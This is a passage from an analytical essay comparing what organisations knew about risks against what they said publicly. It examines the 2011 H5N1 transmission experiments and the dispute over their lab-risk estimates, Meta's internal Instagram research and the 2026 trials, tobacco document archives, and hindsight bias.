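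One of the witnesses is Joseph Weissman, a scientist who worked on ExxonMobil's attempt to make fuel from algae. Lawyers questioned him under oath about a press release in which the company called algae fuel a climate solution that it would soon produce on a large scale. Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, quotes his answer: "All the clauses in there are patently false. And I told them so." Regunberg is a critic of the company and is quoting from its opponent's filing, and a trial may add context. But if Weissman's account holds up, it will be more direct evidence than the platforms or the 1982 projections, because he says he told the company its statement was false.

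## The H5N1 transmission experiments

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists usually use to study how flu passes between people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Critics feared that a laboratory accident, or a terrorist who copied the work, could start a pandemic. Fouchier told a conference that his result was very bad news, whereas Exxon's executives had played down what their scientists found. Virologists and their critics argued in scientific journals about how likely a disaster was. The work stopped and later restarted under rules that outsiders helped to set.

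### Why the groups made such a virus

By early 2012 H5N1 had caused about 600 confirmed human illnesses, and nearly 60% of the patients had died. Experts disagree about whether doctors missed many mild cases, which would make the true death rate lower. The virus rarely spread between people, so most patients had probably caught it from birds. Virologists worried that it might evolve to spread as easily as ordinary flu without becoming less deadly. Others doubted that H5N1 was a major pandemic threat.

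The two groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start spreading between mammals, and which genetic changes would allow it. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they hoped health officials could then watch for those changes in viruses from birds and people. Kawaoka had studied a 1983 outbreak on poultry farms in which a small change had made a mild virus deadly. Scientific American's *Is Bird Flu Waiting to Explode?* describes how this convinced him that scientists urgently needed to understand the threat to people, so they could detect it early or prepare vaccines and treatments. Fouchier also wanted to prove the threat was real, so that governments would work harder on vaccines and on eradicating the virus in birds.

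### What Fouchier said about the danger

Fouchier presented his results in Malta in September 2011. He said that someone had convinced him "to do something really, really stupid", and that the virus had then begun to spread through the air. Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September* reports that he called it "a very dangerous virus", asked whether anyone should do such experiments, and answered yes. In November he told the journal *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

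Fouchier's account was much less alarming by the following February. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that he told a meeting in Washington that the virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and that it spread less well than seasonal flu, though in Malta he had reportedly said it spread just as well. He did not respond when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy. Michael Imperiale, a government adviser who had read Fouchier's manuscript, said it had led him and his colleagues to believe that airborne infection was lethal too.

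In *Science versus Spin*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012) says he thinks Fouchier sounded alarming while he wanted attention for the study and reassuring once alarm threatened its publication. Sandman admits that he is inferring the motive, but the change in Fouchier's statements is on record. He also noticed that scientists on both sides tended to favor the answers that helped their case, even on technical questions unrelated to each other, such as how well ferrets stand in for people and how many mild human cases doctors had missed. Fouchier told outsiders about the danger, but his statements are a poor guide to how large he privately thought it was.

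Fouchier relied on containment to justify going ahead. Staff at Erasmus MC handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, which they kept at low pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards. Filters cleaned the outgoing air. The staff had been vaccinated against H5N1, worked in pairs when handling animals, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after a possible exposure. American and Dutch officials inspected the laboratory. Even so, he told National Geographic in 2014 that an infection there would have "serious consequences".

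### Publication and the first pause

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. The board advises the government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They wanted the journals to leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Some members also questioned whether the two groups had used strict enough containment. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the researchers agreed to its request. Fouchier and Kawaoka still criticised it.

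In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They still defended the work but said they wanted time to discuss it. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu researchers, concluded that withholding details made no practical or scientific sense.

The board reconsidered revised versions of the papers in March. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared by the end of June.

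The researchers extended their pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, saying that some countries now had suitable conditions for the work. The United States did not yet, but in February its health department issued criteria for funding such experiments with H5N1. One required that the new virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important criterion, because making a disease that nature would never produce creates a risk with almost no benefit. The department later extended the criteria to H7N9, another bird flu virus. According to *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014), 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* around the same time to announce that they wanted to make H7N9 transmissible between mammals. Because they announced their plans, critics could this time object before the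 experiments took place.

### One in a thousand or one in billions

In 2014 American government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or transmissible in mammals. The policy allowed exceptions for urgent work.

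The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause. Their paper *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) starts with American records of accidents with dangerous microbes, which show four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is an infection risk of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

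Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill 1% to 60% of those infected. With 7 billion people, this means about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number looks like a mistake. Their final estimate was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, and a 0.01% chance of a pandemic gives 2,000 only if the pandemic kills about 20 million people. Expected deaths are an average over many hypothetical years, in nearly all of which nobody would die.

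In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier used the same accident records to argue that the risk in his laboratory was negligible. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put a worker's chance of catching one below 1 in 70,000 per year. He then lowered that figure for each of his laboratory's safeguards. With ten people working there, he estimated that an infection followed by further spread would occur less than once every 33 billion years.

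The upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range works out to about one pandemic every 850 years, roughly 40 million times as often. The following inputs account for the difference.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the records | 4 | Fewer than 1, counting only viruses | 4 times |
| Workers per laboratory | About 34, the average in the records | 10 | 3.4 times |
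| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed at least 10 times safer | 10 times |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 times |
| Antiviral drugs | No adjustment | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 times |
| Virus released by an infected worker | No adjustment | 1% of the usual amount | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact instead of about 100 | 100 times |
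| Virus adapted to ferrets | No adjustment | Half as transmissible in people | 2 times |

Three of these reductions, for containment, virus release and quarantine, together lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be about once every 330,000 years. He acknowledged that nobody had measured exactly how much each safeguard helped, but he considered his estimates conservative.

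In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of 10 for containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus a worker released by a factor of five to eight at best. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the accident records would already have had vaccines or prompt treatment. They argued that a record with no viral infections did not justify his starting figure, because there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none if the true rate were three times as high.

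Their most damaging objection was that one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. Quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, even perfect quarantine of the other nine could reduce the overall risk of spread by at most a factor of ten.

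Fouchier was right that an average laboratory was a poor guide to his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figures might be too high for laboratories with better containment, and they agreed that risk assessors should take his precautions into account. Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded laboratory infections. But a decade without infections would be expected whether the risk was one in a thousand years or one in billions of years.

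The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced another estimate for the US government in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. A single laboratory would account for only part of that, so the risk per laboratory may be below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. But even the lowest national figure is almost 700,000 times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory. Far fewer US laboratories than that were doing this work, so the average risk per laboratory would still be much higher than his estimate.

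### What the experiments were good for

The disagreement about ferrets concerned the benefits of the research as well as its risk. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this weakened the case for the research, because health officials could use the results to spot dangerous viruses only if ferrets were a good guide to people. Fouchier answered that ferret experiments could reveal general principles of airborne spread, which scientists would then have to check before applying them to people.

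CDC specialists said they had used the findings when deciding to send teams to Cambodia and when assessing H7N9. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but saw no evidence that the findings had improved officials' decisions. They argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money. *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (CIDRAP, 2014), an earlier article by critics, suggested universal flu vaccines and faster vaccine manufacturing, which would help without anyone having to predict which virus would cause the next pandemic.

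### The rules since 2017

The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a new framework for deciding which experiments to fund. Reviewers outside the funding agency had to consider whether the potential benefits justified the risk, whether a safer method would work as well, and whether the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic.

Only four proposals went through this review in the next seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous part of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Epstein thinks they either misunderstood the definition or were describing work that had escaped review. The process was also less open than the debate that led to it, and *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen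 Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish its reviews.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because NIH had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, where the outbreak began. There is no definitive evidence that the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His executive order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties.

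The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, is in force as of December 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, if serious harm to society could follow. The ban also covers mirror organisms. An independent body must review research that might produce these outcomes and recommend whether it can go ahead. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until agencies have set up this system and issued guidance, for which the policy gives deadlines of 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

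This policy would almost certainly make the 2011 experiments ineligible for American funding. But it does not ban privately funded research, and such a ban would take new legislation. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction among scientists, describes 40 suspended projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter rules for over a decade, thought the policy might be either too loose or too strict because so much depended on how officials applied it.

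### An argument in public

Fouchier and his critics published their assumptions, so no lawsuit was needed to find out why they disagreed. Readers could change a number and see how it affected the result. Fouchier thought the chance of a disaster was negligible, so on his estimate there was hardly any gap between his beliefs and his conduct. The experiments were reckless if his critics' estimate was right, but that does not show that he shared their belief and ignored it.

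The public argument came late, however. The United States had no general policy for such experiments when the two groups made their viruses, and Fouchier published his calculation more than three years afterwards. Like the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, whose writers already knew that the Trinity test had been safe, it assessed the danger only after the work was done. Molecular biologists did better in the 1970s, when they paused some genetic engineering experiments and then met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions.

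Openness also carried a risk here that it did not carry for the tobacco companies, since publishing a method might help someone misuse it. The biosecurity board's members first recommended withholding the instructions while still letting the public know that the virus existed and why people feared it, so their recommendation would not have amounted to concealment.

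## Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had copied before she left. The documents included slides that the company's researchers had written for colleagues about how Instagram, its photo-sharing app, affected teenagers. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, replied that the newspaper had misread the slides. But the company knew that some teenagers blamed Instagram for their unhappiness. Scientists still disagree about how often those teenagers were right, so the most useful evidence about Meta's executives is what they did when their staff proposed specific safeguards.

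### One in three

The best-known slide, from 2019, had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Researchers had asked Instagram users aged 13 and over whether they had experienced each of 12 problems. They then asked anyone who said yes whether Instagram had made that problem better, made it worse or had no effect. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), pointed out that the slide meant one in three of the girls who already had body image problems, not of all girls. The Journal had hinted at this by mentioning "teen girls who experience the issues", but many readers missed it.

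Raychoudhury also said that on the other 11 problems, more of the affected girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt. Among boys this was true of all 12. The figures she released for girls include these:

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
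| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Her correction was fair, but comparing how many girls felt better or worse does not settle whether the app was safe. If Instagram makes 38 girls who have thought about suicide feel better and 13 others feel worse, the benefit to the 38 does not help the 13.

A different survey covered 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. Among those who had recently had suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British said the thoughts had started on Instagram. Raychoudhury preferred to describe the same group as about 1% of everyone surveyed, which is roughly 26 teenagers. Instagram had an average of 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, according to company data cited in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law,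 and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). If the same share applied there, that would be about 1,800 teenagers.

The slide saying that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression had the weakest support. It was based on focus groups with 40 teenagers, all of whom Facebook had chosen because they were struggling with body image, low mood or something similar.

### What the answers can show

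In notes it later added to the slides, Facebook correctly wrote that the results were based entirely on participants' perceptions and could not test whether Instagram caused anything. A girl who says Instagram made her lonelier is guessing how lonely she would be without it. She may blame the app for something that happened at school, or fail to notice that it is keeping her from getting enough sleep. *New data*, from technosapiens, a newsletter on teenagers and technology, suggests that teenagers may also report harm because adults keep telling them that social media is harmful.

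But the favourable answers have the same weakness, so Facebook could not dismiss the 32.5% as perception and then use the 51% as evidence that Instagram relieves loneliness. The surveys did show that a sizeable minority of unhappy teenagers thought the app was making things worse, which was a good reason to run an experiment.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Facebook's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to company documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The public learned of the study in November 2025, when a court unsealed filings by American school districts that were suing Meta and other social media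 companies.

According to Carrier Management (2025), the school districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports that staff attributed the finding to a negative "media narrative" about the company, although at least one researcher insisted that the finding was valid. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble what the tobacco companies had done.

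Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for stopping the study. He said it was a pilot to find out whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that they could not (quoted in Legal Reader). People who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may feel better after quitting simply because they expect to, or may say they do. In a drug trial, researchers deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo, but there is no placebo for quitting Facebook.

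This is a real difficulty, and Mercury would be limited evidence even without it, because a week away from Facebook reveals little about what years on Instagram do to a 14-year-old. But academics have published studies with the same flaw and explained it to their readers, and Meta could have done so too. Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the school districts also allege Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been literally true if the pilot had failed, but it left out that the company had tried to measure a closely related harm and had got an unwelcome result.

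### Three proposed safeguards

Teenagers had told Facebook's researchers that the public count of likes on each post made them anxious. In 2019 Instagram began testing the effect of hiding the counts, and accounts of the result differ. The Journal reported that staff told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in 2020 that overall well-being had not changed. The school districts quote internal research which found that users were significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves when the counts were hidden. They also say the company backed away from the change because it hurt business figures, including advertising revenue. Both findings could be right, since people might compare themselves with others less without becoming happier overall.

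In May 2021 the company let users hide like counts but left them visible by default. Senior executives had argued that launching the option would show the press and parents that Facebook cared. If hiding likes did nothing, the option was mainly for show, and if it helped, there was a case for making it the default.

The decision about cosmetic-surgery filters is better documented. These filters make a user's face look surgically altered. Instagram temporarily banned them in October 2019, and the next month Margaret Stewart, a vice-president for product design, proposed making the ban permanent. Several other executives supported her. According to a complaint by state attorneys general, Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in April 2020 because there was clear demand for the filters and he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart told him she would support his decision but thought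 it was wrong given the risks. The company kept a narrower ban on filters that openly promoted surgery.

Zuckerberg and Stewart may have had much the same evidence. Zuckerberg wanted proof of harm before removing something people liked, the same rule Kehoe applied to leaded gasoline. Stewart thought a serious suspicion was enough. Zuckerberg's reason may have been sincere, but he ran the company best placed to collect the missing data, and he could have kept the existing ban while someone collected it.

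The third proposal was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily find and contact them. The school districts say that researchers recommended this in 2019, and that the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams later agreed. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result, and the company did not make the change in 2020. The published extracts do not name the person who made the final decision.

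The company had more than self-reports about contact between adults and minors. In June 2019 its own tests found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram was recommending to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual purposes. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Both figures are in the New Mexico court's findings. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in July 2021, and extended private defaults to under-18s from September 2024.

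### The evidence from outside

Independent researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (The Atlantic, 2024) reports that the effects seem to vary a great deal from one person to another. In the article, the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben blames much of the confusion on imprecise science.

Most of the evidence is correlational. In a 2023 survey of New Mexico high school students, those who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Social media may have made them depressed, depressed students may use it more, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. *New study on girls' social media use*, by technosapiens, describes a survey in which 75% of girls with moderate or severe depressive symptoms said they saw harmful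 suicide-related material on Instagram at least monthly. That material may worsen their depression, but depressed girls may also be more likely to look for it or to have an algorithm show it to them.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but they have mostly involved adults. In the largest, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues, working with Meta, paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who stayed off Facebook and 0.04 among those who stayed off Instagram. That would move an average person up about two places in a ranking of a hundred people. But a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, and participants knew which group they were in. Meta's involvement is evidence against the idea that the company suppressed all research of this kind.

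The estimates in the New Mexico case were much larger. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Estimates like this depend on how much of the extra risk among users is caused by their use. If a share p of teenagers are heavy users and their risk is R times that of the others, the proportion of cases due to heavy use is p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)). For example, if 60% are heavy users and R is 1.36, heavy use accounts for about 18% of cases. That figure falls to about 10% if only half of the extra risk is causal, and to zero if none of it is.

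Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and drew on published studies with stronger designs, but he could not adjust for influences the survey did not ask about. His estimate also covered social media as a whole rather than Instagram alone. In 2024, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, thought they had considered too little of the evidence, and he preferred the state's witnesses, who had also weighed clinical experience and trends in the population.

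### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a jury agreed with New Mexico that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, including sexual exploitation. Jurors had to count the under-18s in the state who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

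Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. He also ordered it to hide like counts from under-18s by default and to keep their accounts private unless a parent agreed otherwise. He refused to order changes to endless scrolling or the recommendation algorithms, partly because of federal protections for speech and for websites that carry other people's content.

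The First Judicial District Court made fairly strong findings about what Meta knew. Judge Biedscheid found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers. He cited testimony about an internal report from 2018 on features that were "addictive-like", and a 2020 presentation on how teenagers' immature judgement made them vulnerable. In a 2022 presentation, staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. One of the two legal grounds for his ruling required the state to prove that Meta acted knowingly. But he attributed this knowledge to the company as a whole and did not name an executive who had privately concluded that Instagram was damaging teenagers' mental health, whereas the appeals judges in the tobacco case were able to point to particular people.

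The Los Angeles trial concerned one woman, 20-year-old Kaley G.M., who said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March, a day after the New Mexico verdict, the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the dangers. Good Morning America (2026) reported that ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on each of those questions. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

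The second sum required a finding of malice. In California that can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the jurors did not have to decide that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children. They also did not have to decide whether Instagram harms teenagers in general. Meta responded that teenage mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July.

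A larger case, a federal trial of claims by several states, opened in Oakland on 18 August but ended before anyone could rule on what Meta knew. According to the California Attorney General, the states accused Meta of misleading users and their families about how serious the risks were. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, had described one way Meta's figures could do this. The company's public reports measured the violations of its own rules that it could detect, not how often users had harmful experiences, so a low number could be accurate and still mislead a parent.

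Meta settled on 26 August with 48 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. Zuckerberg had been due to testify, according to the Free Speech Center. The company will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the New Jersey attorney general's figures, reported in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The higher amount depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making their own payments. Meta also agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default and to block their access to filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, the change Stewart had asked for almost seven years earlier. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

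### Known, suspected and contested harm

Meta's staff knew from their own measurements that its recommendations were putting children in touch with predatory adults. They also knew that many teenagers had trouble putting the app down. It was reasonable to suspect that like counts and filters made some girls feel worse, and the company investigated the effect of like counts but apparently not that of filters. Whether Instagram has made depression more common among teenagers was contested in 2020 and still is.

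The tobacco comparison therefore works best for the risk from predatory adults, where the company had figures, a proposed remedy and an estimate of how many users it would lose by adopting the remedy. It works less well for depression, because Meta's researchers had surveys and a disputed pilot study, whereas chemists at R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris were trying to remove known carcinogens from smoke by the early 1960s.

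### A reason to study less

Meta's own research badly damaged its case in court. The states relied heavily on it, according to EPIC, a privacy group. When the settlement was announced, the District of Columbia's attorney general said Meta had lied about safety when "its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful" (News From The States). A competitor that had never surveyed teenagers would have given its opponents much less evidence to use. Meta's internal slides look terrible to a jury because, as Raychoudhury had explained, they highlight the worst results in order to find problems.

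In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's leak, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. That count does not show which questions, if any, the lawyers had ruled out.

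A company can be negligent over a danger it should have discovered, so ignorance is not a complete defence. Much of Meta's legal trouble also came from the difference between what it found and what it told people, so publishing the 2019 surveys with their caveats might have protected it better than never doing them. But publishing bad news harms a company immediately, and a company that avoids such research may never be sued.

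Biedscheid's order partly addresses this by requiring Meta to keep its research data available and by letting university boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify. Scientific American reported that the states' settlement will also create a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Neither arrangement fully replaces internal research, since only Meta can hide the like counts of a million randomly chosen teenagers and measure the effect.

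## What documents and later testimony can show about private belief

How internal papers became public affects which other papers are missing. Outsiders learned what Meta's researchers had told their colleagues because one employee copied the files and lawsuits later forced the release of more. ExxonMobil published some of its own papers. The US government took 33 years to declassify the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. Rotblat kept personal papers, which historians have since compared with his essay.

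### Leaks, lawsuits and archives

The largest collection of this kind began with a leak. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and one set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). According to UCSF Library, Glantz gave the papers to the library, and the company sued to remove them and lost. Leaks make documents public quickly, but a leaker tends to take whatever looks most damaging and may leave behind a reply that corrected a worrying memo.

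Legal discovery produced far more documents than the leak. When Minnesota settled its lawsuit in 1998, the companies had to put millions of documents in public depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. An agreement with 46 other states also required the American companies to publish their papers online. The companies could have taken the papers down in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*, but UCSF opened a permanent archive in 2002. It started with 40 million pages, roughly ten thousand times as many as the leak. The UCSF Library search page gives the total as 14 million documents, and a 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents* gives more than 19 million.

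Most of these documents were not picked for effect, and they include customers' letters and newspaper clippings. But an archive of about 14 million documents will contain shocking sentences whatever most of the staff thought. If only one document in a million had such a sentence, a critic could still find 14. A company that nobody has sued would look innocent by comparison, because fewer of its documents would be public.

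Reading more of a company's internal documents can also show that assumptions about what its staff believed were wrong. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found that Philip Morris scientists consistently thought other factors were at least as important as nicotine in keeping people smoking. That fits neither the chief executives' 1994 denials that nicotine was addictive nor the simpler story that people at the company privately attributed smoking entirely to nicotine.

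The archive also has large gaps. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* contains little about Imperial Tobacco or Swedish Match because the lawsuits did not include them. Companies still withhold papers that they say are privileged. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, these include drafts of presentations to government advisers, which may reveal more than the versions that lawyers approved. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that the companies had a history of destroying documents, so findings from the archive probably understate what they did. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check what the destroyed documents said.

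Some surviving papers are also hard to interpret. *Key to the Future* explains that British American Tobacco's staff used "transit" and "general trade" as euphemisms for smuggling. A researcher who searched only for "smuggling" would miss papers that used these terms instead.

People may write frankly in secret government documents because they do not expect the public to read them, but officials decide what to release and when. The 1943 report on atmospheric ignition, for example, remains unpublished. Diaries and private letters can show doubts that official minutes leave out. Lilienthal's diary makes it easier to see that Fermi changed his position on the hydrogen bomb within a weekend. But owners or their families can remove pages, and junior engineers seldom leave their papers to a library.

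### Historians on both sides of a trial

Historians testifying under oath have drawn opposite conclusions from the tobacco record. Dozens have worked for the cigarette companies and far fewer for their opponents. The companies' historians relied mainly on newspapers, magazines, schoolbooks and opinion polls, and testified that Americans had long known smoking was dangerous. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who testifies for smokers, objects that these historians mostly ignored the companies' internal papers and campaign to create doubt. Allan Brandt used those papers when he testified for the government before Judge Kessler.

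Both sides in tobacco lawsuits can cite the same 1954 Gallup poll. It found that about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten believed it did. A company can use the first figure to argue that smokers had been warned, while a smoker's lawyer can use the second to argue that the industry's denials could still influence people.

Proctor is paid for his testimony too, so payment alone does not show who is right. The sources each witness left out are a more useful guide. Newspapers are good evidence of what the public had heard, but they cannot show what a research director told his company's president.

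### Remembering a belief after the outcome

Memoirs and interviews are also open to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814.

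One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence stating what had happened, and Fischhoff told each group something different. There were 20 students in each group, and their average estimates were as follows:

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
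| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although at most one of the outcomes could have happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all versions of the experiment, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

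The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told that the British had won rated a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An engineer's worried memo can likewise seem more important after a disaster than it did at the time, when it may have been one of fifty papers on a manager's desk.

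Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not been told the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked students to guess what people who did not know the outcome had said, the error was 8.7 points. He also describes a study in which the task was closer to writing a memoir. People estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

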